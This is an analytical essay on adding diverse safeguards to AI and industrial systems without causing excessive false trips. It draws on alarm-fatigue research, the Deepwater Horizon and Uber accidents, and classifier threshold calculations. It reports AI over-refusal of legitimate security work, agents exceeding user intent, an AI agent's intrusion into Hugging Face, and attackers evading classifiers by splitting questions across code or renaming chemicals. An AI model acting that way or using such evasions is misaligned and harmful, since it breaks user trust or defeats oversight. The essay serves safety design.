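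Tests can fill part of this gap. The earlier experiments with Anthropic's classifiers showed that filters can stop most attempts to extract forbidden information, though they could not show how many of those attempts would have led to real harm. Safeguards can also slow down attackers who eventually succeed, which gives defenders more time to respond.

The Hugging Face intrusion also provides some evidence of this benefit. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, safeguards like those that obstructed the defenders could have helped prevent the intrusion. However, this is OpenAI's own judgement about a hypothetical case, and a detected attack may still succeed. Still, an intrusion does more harm than a few hours' delay in analysing it, so the incident is a poor argument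 for removing safeguards.

### Verified access for professionals

Developers mainly respond by relaxing safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked. These checks give them evidence that a prompt cannot, because anyone can type that they are on the blue team, but a company registration and an employer's email account are harder to fake.

OpenAI started such a scheme in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) admitted that restrictions had caused friction for people doing legitimate work. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) said that by April the company was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to permit more security work. The scheme was five months old when the intrusion happened, but Hugging Face joined only afterwards.

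In July, Anthropic similarly blocked high-risk security work by default but let defenders apply for an exception. The October version of this scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, and is open to individuals as well as organisations on paid plans. The higher levels cover authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, including critical infrastructure. Anthropic has also introduced a programme for life scientists.

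Verification cannot keep out every attacker. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, an application form for vetted security users, that it does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. A criminal might also steal a verified user's account, which is presumably one reason Anthropic requires stronger login checks and frequent replacement of access keys. Both companies still apply their usage rules to verified users, and Anthropic normally keeps these users' data to look for misuse, so verified access preserves some of the oversight that is lost when refused users go elsewhere.

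Another approach is to judge the request more carefully instead of the person. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes weighing how much an answer would contribute to an attack, and how harmful that attack could be, against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. The framework also considers the request's technical difficulty. Under this framework, a model might explain an attack that has already happened but refuse to plan a new one. Users would not need to submit an application, but an attacker could still present a plan as a record of past events.

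### Verified access in an emergency

Verification takes time that a company under attack may not have. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, down from an earlier target of seven business days, but Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours. A company that applied only after discovering an intrusion might not be approved until the most urgent work was over. On many of Anthropic's products, an administrator must then turn on the access, which could be difficult if the intruder has also compromised the company's accounts.

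Companies often bring in outside specialists after an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, but these specialists face another obstacle. A security firm with Defense Access for its own systems needs separate approval to use it for clients, a decision that is meant to take about a week. The victim could therefore have verified access while the investigators it hires do not.

Anthropic warns that even approved users may meet refusals. A security team that depends on AI therefore has reason to arrange verified access in advance and keep a tested model on its own machines. The local model is a diverse backup because a provider's filters cannot disable it. It has the usual drawbacks of a backup, since someone has to pay for the hardware, keep the model up to date and check that it can do the work.

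## Do false trips lead people to weaken or switch off safeguards?

If an AI model refuses a company's request, the company can take its work to another model. People who work with the same alarm or shutdown system every day usually can't replace it, but they can ignore it, change its limit or switch it off. In the pressure vessel example, bypassing both channels for about 78 hours a year was enough to cancel the benefit of the second. Experiments show fairly clearly that people stop responding to unreliable alarms. There is less evidence that false trips lead people to disable safeguards, and almost none of it concerns safeguards of different designs.

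### Experiments with unreliable alarms

Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect, and usually cite Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* for it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured the effect in 138 students who did a demanding task while alarms went off. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% responded to either all of the alarms or none of them.

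Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and a student responds to a random quarter of them, the student misses three-quarters of the real hazards that set off an alarm. The student also decides correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who ignores every alarm.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of alarm reliability. In the experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while a detector checked containers of the finished product and showed a red light for any it classified as faulty. When the light came on, the students could send the container back or let it pass. The detector flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones in every group. The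 researchers varied only how many containers were faulty, so between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group.

By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% of the alarms were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. The detector flagged 80% of the faults, but students in the 10% group would have corrected only about 13% of all faults. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. False alarms did not make the students doubt the green light, so those who ignored the alarms let nearly everything pass.

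Ignoring the alarms was reasonable under the rules of the experiment. A student lost two points for either missing a hazard or responding to a false alarm, so the best response to an alarm that was usually false was to ignore it and continue the arithmetic. In a real plant, missing a hazard is usually much worse, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily people ignore alarms when lives are at stake.

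In a second experiment, 80 other students could check a container before deciding what to do. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do any arithmetic. Hardly anyone now ignored the alarms. Students whose alarms were 90% false checked nearly all of them, and made the right decision after 98% of alarms. But checking slowed the work, and students in the groups whose alarms were true at most half the time completed about 19% fewer supply orders than those in the first experiment.

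Making each check take about 14 seconds changed little, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Giving students another task did affect how they responded. Control room staff who have the time and instruments to check an alarm can therefore probably tolerate many more false ones. A diverse instrument could provide a second reading to check the alarm against, a benefit that the formulas for automatic voting leave out. But the students took part in short sessions and could not switch the alarm off.

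### Why most alarms about rare hazards are false

Real safeguards are often meant to detect hazards much rarer than the faulty containers in these experiments. Suppose one request in 100,000 to a chatbot is harmful, and a classifier flags 0.05% of all requests. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 5,000. Even if it catches all 100 harmful requests, 4,900 of its flags (98%) are false. If it catches only half of them, 99% of its flags are false.

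For half its flags to be correct, the classifier would have to catch every harmful request and wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 100,000. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on how security teams handle alerts, credits Axelsson with formalising this problem. Two decades later, the survey describes it as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

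An analyst who has to read 5,000 flagged requests to find at most 100 harmful ones will probably get tired of false flags, unlike a classifier that blocks requests automatically. Security teams therefore set a threshold and investigate only the alerts above it, but this means they can miss early signs of an attack. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first probed the company's systems in ways that set off only low-confidence alerts, all of which fell below the threshold for further action.

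A diverse backup has an even worse ratio of false to useful trips, because it matters only when the main safeguard has failed. In the pressure vessel example, a real emergency occurs every ten years and the computer misses 1% of them, so the vessel needs the relay switch about once in 1,000 years. If the switch causes a false trip every five years, it causes 200 false trips for each time it is needed. An operator could see eight false trips in a 40-year career and never see the switch prevent an accident. Based on that experience, the switch won't seem worth having, even though it may be well worth it.

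### What happens at work

Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. Their computers warn them when two aircraft may come too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these warnings and classed 45% as false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the warning appeared. This fits the second chemical plant experiment, since controllers can follow the aircraft on their screens without relying on the warning.

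Hospitals have reported more trouble with alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications, some of which describe staff who respond late, turn down the volume or deactivate alarms. In another review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts found mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled the alarms. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* reports that nurses in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, often deliberately disabled alarms in units with frequent false alarms.

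Much of this research relies on questionnaires, and Michels and colleagues did not assess its quality. A survey can show that nurses who hear many false alarms also disable more alarms, but understaffing might cause both. Too many true alarms can also wear staff down, according to Michels and colleagues, so removing the false ones may not be enough.

A study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, gives a better idea of how false alarms can harm patients. Doctors miss about one in four adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use AI tools that point out possible ones. *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy* is the researchers' account of the study, which compared two such tools and included more than 3,000 patients. Without a tool, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.3% of patients. The figure was 50.4% with a tool whose false-positive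 rate was 0.6%, but only 43.4% with one whose rate was 3.2%.

Both tools were highly sensitive, so the researchers attribute the difference partly to alarm fatigue. That is plausible, but the tools were separate products and may have differed in other ways. The result suggests that a detector that works well by itself can add no protection when people have to act on its alerts.

The evidence on public warnings is mixed. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to act early. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk* questions the usual view that false alarms make people take bad weather less seriously, but it asked people about their beliefs and did not observe how they responded to warnings.

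### The silent alarm on Deepwater Horizon

Eleven people died when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, after gas surged up from the well. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes a standard practice of setting certain gas detectors to "inhibited" so that false alarms would not wake crew members. A detector in this mode still reported gas to a control panel, but no alarm sounded.

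The Coast Guard attributes this account to Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician. Williams testified that managers did not want people "woke up at three o'clock in the morning" (Claims Journal, 2010). The system had been in this state for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). Williams said he had told his supervisors about it, and they answered that their orders were to leave it that way.

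Transocean, the rig's owner, released statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*). The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because gas alarms went off on the bridge that night and the Coast Guard says only that the crew had inhibited some of the detectors.

It is unclear how many lives a louder alarm would have saved. The people who died were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits. Drilling mud and gas were already pouring onto the drill floor, so people there would have known something was wrong without an alarm.

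A different decision may have mattered more. The detectors at the engine room air inlets could sound an alarm on the bridge but could not shut down the engines automatically. The bridge crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to shut them down, and nobody did so. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown system elsewhere on the rig.

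The investigation is good evidence that false alarms can lead managers to silence a safeguard for months. It doesn't show that diversity was to blame, because one type of detector that often gives false alarms is enough to cause the same reaction.

### The brakes on Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, so it had two differently designed systems that could brake in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report explains why neither prevented the collision.

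Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which made her path hard to predict. About 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it waited one second before acting, which left almost no time to slow down.

Uber had programmed this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. Sudden braking for something that isn't there can also cause a crash. The delay was supposed to give the system time to confirm the hazard or the operator time to take over. The operator had been looking at a phone. The Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

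The Volvo's own emergency braking was the diverse layer, and Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving. The Board's reported reasons had more to do with integration than with false trips. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The Volvo's brake controller also had no rule for choosing between the two systems' commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own braking system switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's braking active alongside its own system.

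Uber thus weakened one safeguard because it was concerned about false alarms, and did without the other because the two designs were difficult to combine. That is a real drawback of diversity. But the safeguard Uber did without would probably have saved Herzberg's life if the company had solved the integration problem first, as it did afterwards.

### Sagan's argument about added guards

Adding protection can also change how people behave even without false trips. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan bases his argument about guards partly on two such reactions, shirking and overcompensation (taking larger risks because one feels protected). The argument also rests on common-mode error, which for guards means that a new recruit may secretly work for the attackers.

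Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives an example of overcompensation similar to the pressure vessel. If a machine has a second limit detector, people may run it past the first limit because they expect the backup to catch any problem. Norman adds a fourth mechanism, which fits false trips better than Sagan's three do. When a safeguard gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers will bypass it, for instance by propping open a locked door. He illustrates this with everyday examples but does not measure how often it happens.

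Bunn agreed that guards affect one another's performance but pointed out that more guards can also make each one more effective. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, while a larger force may stay and fight. A site with more guards can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. In one of Bunn's models, a lone guard is 10% effective, but each guard becomes more effective as the force grows, and a force of nine stops almost every attack.

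Like Sagan's, this curve rests on assumed numbers, so it doesn't prove that adding guards works. Bunn proposed using mock attacks on nuclear sites to test how a force's size affects its performance. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, was more critical and argued that an earlier article in the same journal had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan identifies that article as Sagan's.

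Ghaffarzadegan tested the three mechanisms with a simulated site that needs ten fully effective guards and begins with eight. Managers keep hiring until security seems adequate. In the version with infiltrators, the managers' ability to vet and supervise guards does not grow with the force, so a rising share of guards work for the attackers. Security improves at first but falls before it reaches the target, so the managers hire even more guards. Security recovers when the managers expand vetting and supervision along with the force.

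Shirking alone did not stop the site from reaching its security target, so Ghaffarzadegan describes the result as inefficiency rather than a backfire. But his figures show that hiring extra guards but stopping too early could make the site less secure. Each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is 20% larger than necessary, and eventually levels off at 55%. If ten guards are needed, twelve are worth only 8.4 fully effective ones, and it takes 18 to be worth ten again. The simulated managers avoid ending up with a weaker force only because they keep hiring.

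Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either. Managers who felt secure opened more risky facilities, but they also hired guards for them and cut back when security fell. Overcompensation still left the site with little margin, so infiltrators could do more damage.

The simulation shows which mechanisms could make a system less safe under its assumptions, but not how often they do. Of its findings, the one that probably applies best to diverse safeguards is that supervision must expand as layers are added, since each new design needs its own tests, repairs and procedures.

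### Have AI developers relaxed their safeguards?

An operator who bypasses a safety switch affects one plant, whereas an AI company can change a classifier's threshold for millions of people in an afternoon. Many of those people complain to the company when its safeguards get in their way.

OpenAI has said that it relaxed restrictions partly because of their effect on ordinary users. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for people's mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. He added that OpenAI now had new tools, had mitigated the serious risks, and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

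If Altman was right, most users gained something and vulnerable people lost little. His statement is good evidence of why OpenAI changed its policy, but it is poor evidence of how the change affected safety. It gave no figures for how often ChatGPT had needlessly held back, or for how often it had failed to protect someone before and after the new tools.

Anthropic narrowed Claude Fable 5's biology filter, but after researchers got around the model's security safeguards, it added a classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often. A successful attack or a government order can lead a developer to tighten safeguards despite complaints about refusals.

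Developers also lower safeguards for reasons unrelated to false trips. For the July 2026 hacking test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reduced refusals of cyber requests, according to SANS.

### Approval by habit

AI agents that write and run code often ask the user for permission before a step that could do damage, such as deleting files. The user is then part of the safeguard, and every unnecessary request is a kind of false trip. In a March 2026 post about Claude Code, its programming agent, Anthropic wrote that users approve 93% of these requests and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

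The 93% figure alone does not prove that people approve by habit. If 93% of the proposed steps were harmless, a user who read every prompt carefully would approve the same share. To measure habit, researchers would have to include some harmful steps and count how often users approved them, much as airports test screeners by sending fake weapons through the scanner.

Users who are tired of the prompts can also start Claude Code in a mode that skips them, which is a clearer case of switching off a safeguard. Anthropic's post describes a compromise in which a classifier makes many of the decisions. In a small set of real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed about 17%. A user who reads every prompt might do better than the classifier, but one who has turned the prompts off won't catch any of these actions before they do damage.

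### Tuning and loosening

A fall in false trips may mean that engineers have tuned a safeguard so that it still catches as many real hazards, or that they have loosened it and given up some protection.

The detector in the chemical plant experiments flags 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. Suppose an engineer loosens it by raising its threshold until it flags only 10% of good containers. In the standard model of such detectors, readings from good and faulty containers follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under that model, the loosened detector would flag only about 43% of faulty containers. To flag only 10% of good containers and still catch 80% of faulty ones, the detector needs better information, such as a more precise measurement.

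If the detector acts automatically, loosening it this way removes nearly half of its protection. The result is different if a person has to respond, because people respond more often when more of the alarms are true. Suppose about 5% of containers are faulty and the share of alarms people respond to matches the share that are true, as it did for most of Bliss and colleagues' students.

| Detector | Faulty containers flagged | Alarms that are true | Faults that people correct |
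|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Loosened (higher threshold) | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| Tuned (better measurement) | 80% | 31% | 25% |

Loosening barely changes the number of faults people correct here, because their greater trust in the alarm makes up for the faults the detector now misses. Tuning triples that number. With other figures, loosening could help or do harm, so a designer needs to know how people respond to an alarm as well as how accurate it is.

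To tell tuning from loosening, we need the false-positive and false-negative rates before and after the change, measured on similar cases. The colonoscopy study comes closest, although it compared two products rather than one product before and after a change. The tool with fewer false positives also helped doctors find adenomas in more patients, so its lower false-positive rate did not come with weaker protection. Anthropic's redesigned classifiers, which refused less traffic than the previous ones, may be another example of tuning, but attackers found too few weaknesses in either version to be sure.

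The two accident cases are easier to classify, because both changes loosened a safeguard without making detection more accurate. Inhibiting a gas detector on Deepwater Horizon silenced it for real gas as well as for false alarms, and Uber's one-second delay applied to real pedestrians as well as to false detections.

Switching a safeguard off can still be the right decision. The crew of the Lufthansa flight with the frozen sensors had evidence that the angle-of-attack protection was wrong at that moment, and they regained normal control only after it turned off. The managers on Deepwater Horizon knew only that some of the rig's alarms were usually false, so they could not tell whether the next one would be.

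The published figures do not settle the question for ChatGPT or Fable 5. Altman gave no error rates. Anthropic reported an 85% fall in biology questions passed from Fable 5 to a weaker model, but that does not by itself show how many dangerous questions now get an answer. Each company could find out by running the same dangerous and harmless requests through the old and new versions. Publishing both sets of results would let outsiders judge the change, but detailed figures on what gets through might also help attackers.

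## How can a diverse layer be added without adding many false trips?

People may ignore or switch off a safeguard that often trips by mistake, so designers have good reason to keep false trips rare. Two-of-three voting, defensive software design and two-stage cascades can each help. Designers can also make the added layer very simple, reset the thresholds of all the layers together, choose a milder response than a full stop, or run the new layer silently before allowing it to act.

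### A simple backup beside a complex system

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one is a computer with about 100,000 lines of code and a target of no more than 1 failure per 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and does much less. Because this pair was difficult to assess, Littlewood and Rushby looked for a better way to estimate how often two such channels fail together (*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, 2012).

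Engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of two complex channels to find how often both will fail. Some demands are harder to handle than others, so if one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by instead estimating the probability that the simple channel has any design fault that could ever make it miss a demand. They call a channel without such a fault "perfect", and a very simple channel has a fair chance of being so.

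Suppose the complex channel misses 1 in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple one has a fault. At worst, a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The chance that both miss a demand is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. We can multiply these numbers because the simple channel either has a fault or doesn't before the demand arrives, so a failure of the complex channel doesn't change the chance that the simple one is faulty.

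The two channels may still share a mistake in their requirements. Littlewood and Rushby make a separate allowance for this, which in their example is also 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 1 in 50,000. Better channels would not reduce this allowance, so even if the complex channel failed ten times less often and the simple one were a hundred times less likely to have a fault, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. The method also requires estimating the probability that a channel is perfect, which nobody had experience doing in 2012. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later considered a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

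Simplicity can reduce false trips in the same way. If only a design fault can make the simple channel trip falsely, the expected rate of false trips is the chance of such a fault multiplied by how often a faulty channel would trip falsely. For example, if there is a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that causes one false trip a year, the expected rate is one false trip per century.

In the pressure vessel example, which has one emergency every ten years, a backup with these figures would prevent about one missed emergency in 10,000 years. It would be worth having if a false trip did less than about 1/100 of the harm of a miss. If it tripped falsely once in five years, like the relay switch, the limit would be about 1/2,000. But Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures, and a worn contact can trip a relay whose design is perfect.

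### Choosing what a monitor should detect

Littlewood and Rushby also analyse monitors, which check a working system and raise an alarm when it seems to misbehave. A monitor adds the risk of false alarms, which the working system cannot raise by itself. A 1-in-1,000 chance that the monitor has a fault may be low enough when the concern is missed hazards. If a false alarm could do serious harm, the chance of a fault that causes one may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that even a faulty monitor would seldom raise an alarm.

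A monitor can also act at the wrong time without having a fault. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a failed data connection. But the Airbus A300 had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument screens while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so proving its software correct would not have prevented the reset. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution for that system.

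Efforts to prevent false alarms can also disable a backup. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. This condition made the backup depend on the system it was checking. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added it to avoid false alarms.

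They would have preferred a monitor that checks how fuel is distributed among the tanks. It could have warned the pilots much earlier in the flight and would probably cause few false alarms. A false alarm would also do little harm, because the pilots would just work through their usual checks.

### Keeping total false trips fixed

Adding a classifier usually makes an AI system stricter as well as more diverse, and it is easy to credit diversity for protection that comes from strictness. Suppose one classifier wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests and misses 10% of harmful ones. A company adds a second that wrongly blocks a different 1% and misses four-fifths of the harmful requests that get past the first. Misses fall from 10% to 8%, but false blocks double to 2%. If the company had instead made the first classifier more sensitive until it wrongly blocked 2%, misses would have fallen to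 about 6%. (Like the earlier chemical plant example, these calculations assume that each classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width.)

A company can add a layer without adding false blocks by fixing the total it will accept and resetting every threshold to keep to that total. It can then fairly compare how many harmful requests get through with and without the new layer. If the total is 1% of harmless requests, two equally good classifiers that wrongly block different requests can each block about 0.5%. Each then needs a higher threshold and misses 15.1% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for one classifier using the full 1%. How many the pair misses depends on how many of the first classifier's misses the second one catches.

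| Share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses | Harmful requests that get past both |
|---|---|
| 15% (independent misses) | 2.3% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 66% | 10.0% (same as one classifier) |
| 80% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 15.1% |

The second classifier therefore has to catch more than about a third of what the first one misses. If it catches less, the higher thresholds outweigh its benefit, and the company would get better protection from one classifier.

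An uneven split of the budget is sometimes better. If the second classifier's misses are independent but it catches only 20% of harmful requests when it wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, an even split raises misses to 12.1%. Giving it only a twentieth of the budget lowers them to 9.7%, slightly better than the first classifier alone. Such a small gain may not justify maintaining a second classifier.

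The higher thresholds are necessary only because the two classifiers wrongly block different requests. If they wrongly blocked the same ones, both could keep their original thresholds, and adding the second classifier could not increase misses. The guards in Luo and Han's experiments wrongly blocked many of the same requests, so their thresholds would have needed a smaller increase.

The company can also add the two scores and set one limit for the total, so that moderately high scores from both classifiers are enough to block a request. For two equally good, independent classifiers, misses would fall to about 0.3%, compared with 2.3% when either can block a request alone. Cunningham and colleagues combined scores this way when they compared pairs of detectors at a fixed refusal rate, and found that nearly equal weights worked best for the probe and the classifier. But a very low score from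 one can cancel a high score from the other, so this rule does not suit a backup that has to block requests on its own.

### Milder responses to a doubtful signal

A false alarm does less harm if it triggers a milder response than a full stop. A chatbot, for example, could give a partial answer, switch to a weaker model or run a slower check.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers, which it calls safe completions. Its earlier model o3 decided whether to answer mainly by judging the user's intent. It fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance, but refused when a request for the same information was worded slightly more suspiciously. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training that judges the answer instead. Each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and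 1, and the reward is their product. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The model can get a higher reward by giving general information or suggesting a safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare a model trained to refuse with a new model that differed only in its safety training. The new training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and slightly more helpful. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time.

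However, the model with the new training was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe, because unsafe answers generally became milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

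All these results come from OpenAI, and another model graded most of the answers. They also come from changing one safeguard, not adding a layer. Still, the controlled comparison is fairly good evidence that a milder response can help legitimate users without much loss of safety. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious method, in which the model refuses the same requests but adds explanations and alternatives to its refusals. This would not reduce the number of false refusals, but each one would do less harm.

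Another option is to pass a suspicious request to a less capable model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, by sending suspicious security requests to the older GPT-5.2. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no measured rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its index, a weaker Claude model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks. Those tasks are not a sample of ordinary traffic, so the rate for most users could be very different.

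Switching to another model can be more disruptive than it sounds. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback. When the safeguards on the newer Opus 5 switch models, the rest of the conversation stays on the less capable model unless the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the safeguard again. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the Opus 5 checks also cover files and search results, so a user may lose the stronger model because of text someone else wrote.

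OpenAI also pauses some GPT-5.6 answers about security or biology for an extra automated check, then continues or withholds them. Users who don't want to wait can retry with a faster but less capable model. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, the check may temporarily apply to all its requests. OpenAI's help page gives no figures for how often these checks happen or how long users wait.

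For AI agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI advises developers to deny unauthorised actions and pause ambiguous ones until a person approves them. If nobody is available to review an action, the system should block it. This can work well if few actions need approval, but people who receive too many requests may approve them out of habit.

### What a milder response lets through

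The single classifier wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests and catches 90% of harmful ones. If switching flagged requests to a weaker model did legitimate users only a tenth of the harm of a refusal, the company could flag 10% of legitimate requests for the same total harm to users. The classifier would then catch 99% of harmful requests, though the weaker model may still give an attacker some help.

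Answering with the weaker model gives better protection than refusing if that model is useless to attackers. If it is 20% as useful to them as the stronger model, the system prevents only about 79% of the harm, compared with 90% for refusals. Answering with the weaker model therefore gives better protection only if that model is less than about 9% as useful to attackers as the stronger one.

Anthropic made a similar choice for Fable 5 by combining a wide safety margin with a fallback model. How much harm gets through depends on the task. Anthropic says Opus 5, which answers blocked biology questions, cannot help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can. But Anthropic found that the fallback model could also identify the software weaknesses that Amazon's researchers had Fable 5 identify.

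Developers could also match the response to how dangerous a request is. Anthropic divides security requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as analysing logs. It intends to block the two more dangerous categories and allow benign requests, but it also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin. A developer could refuse prohibited requests and send only doubtful ones to a weaker model. That would reduce the harm from false alarms, but each response would need its own threshold and tests, and the rules for choosing a response could contain errors.

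### Trial running

In a trial run, a new layer receives real signals and records what it would have done, but it cannot act. Anthropic's month-long shadow deployment was one such trial. On a busy AI system, a trial run can precisely measure how often the layer would interfere. In the earlier example of 5,000 flags in ten million requests, the margin of random error would be about 3%. Staff can read a sample of the flagged requests to estimate how many were legitimate.

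The trial gives much less information about misses. If 100 of the ten million requests are harmful and the classifier flags 90 of them, the other ten are among almost ten million unflagged requests. Staff would have to read about a million requests on average to find each one. Cunningham and colleagues measured misses separately, by having people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. The attackers found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours.

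A trial at a single plant may not measure false trips well. If the relay switch would trip falsely once in five years on average, there is an 82% chance that a one-year trial will record no false trips. A hundred similar vessels would record about 20 in the same year. Across all hundred vessels, though, the computer would miss a real emergency only about once in ten years, so the trial would probably not show whether the switch works when it is needed.

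A silent trial also doesn't show how people will react to the new layer. People have no reason to bypass a switch that never interrupts them, and attackers have no reason to adapt to a classifier that never blocks them. The trial may also miss integration faults, because the new layer never has to move a valve or override another command.

The new layer gives no protection during the trial, which may be unacceptable if a single miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic instead started with a very broad biology filter for Fable 5 and narrowed it later, so the company did not have to leave dangerous requests unblocked while it measured false alarms.

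### When to remove a layer

Engineers have good reason to remove a layer if its false trips and faults do more harm than the hazards that only it stops would. To find out what the layer contributes, they can test the system against realistic hazards with and without it. If removing the layer reduces false trips, they should also make the remaining layers more sensitive until the system has as many false trips as before. If the system then misses no more hazards than it did with the layer, the layer is a good candidate for removal.

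Anthropic had broadly similar evidence when it replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single classifier that read both sides of the conversation. Attackers had evaded the input classifier by scattering pieces of a harmful question through computer code, and the output classifier by telling the chatbot to use harmless names for dangerous chemicals, such as calling them food flavourings. The single classifier did better against attackers. Cunningham and colleagues noted that a separate output classifier could still add protection but chose the simpler system. Because Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a better-informed one, this does not show that removing a layer alone would have been safe.

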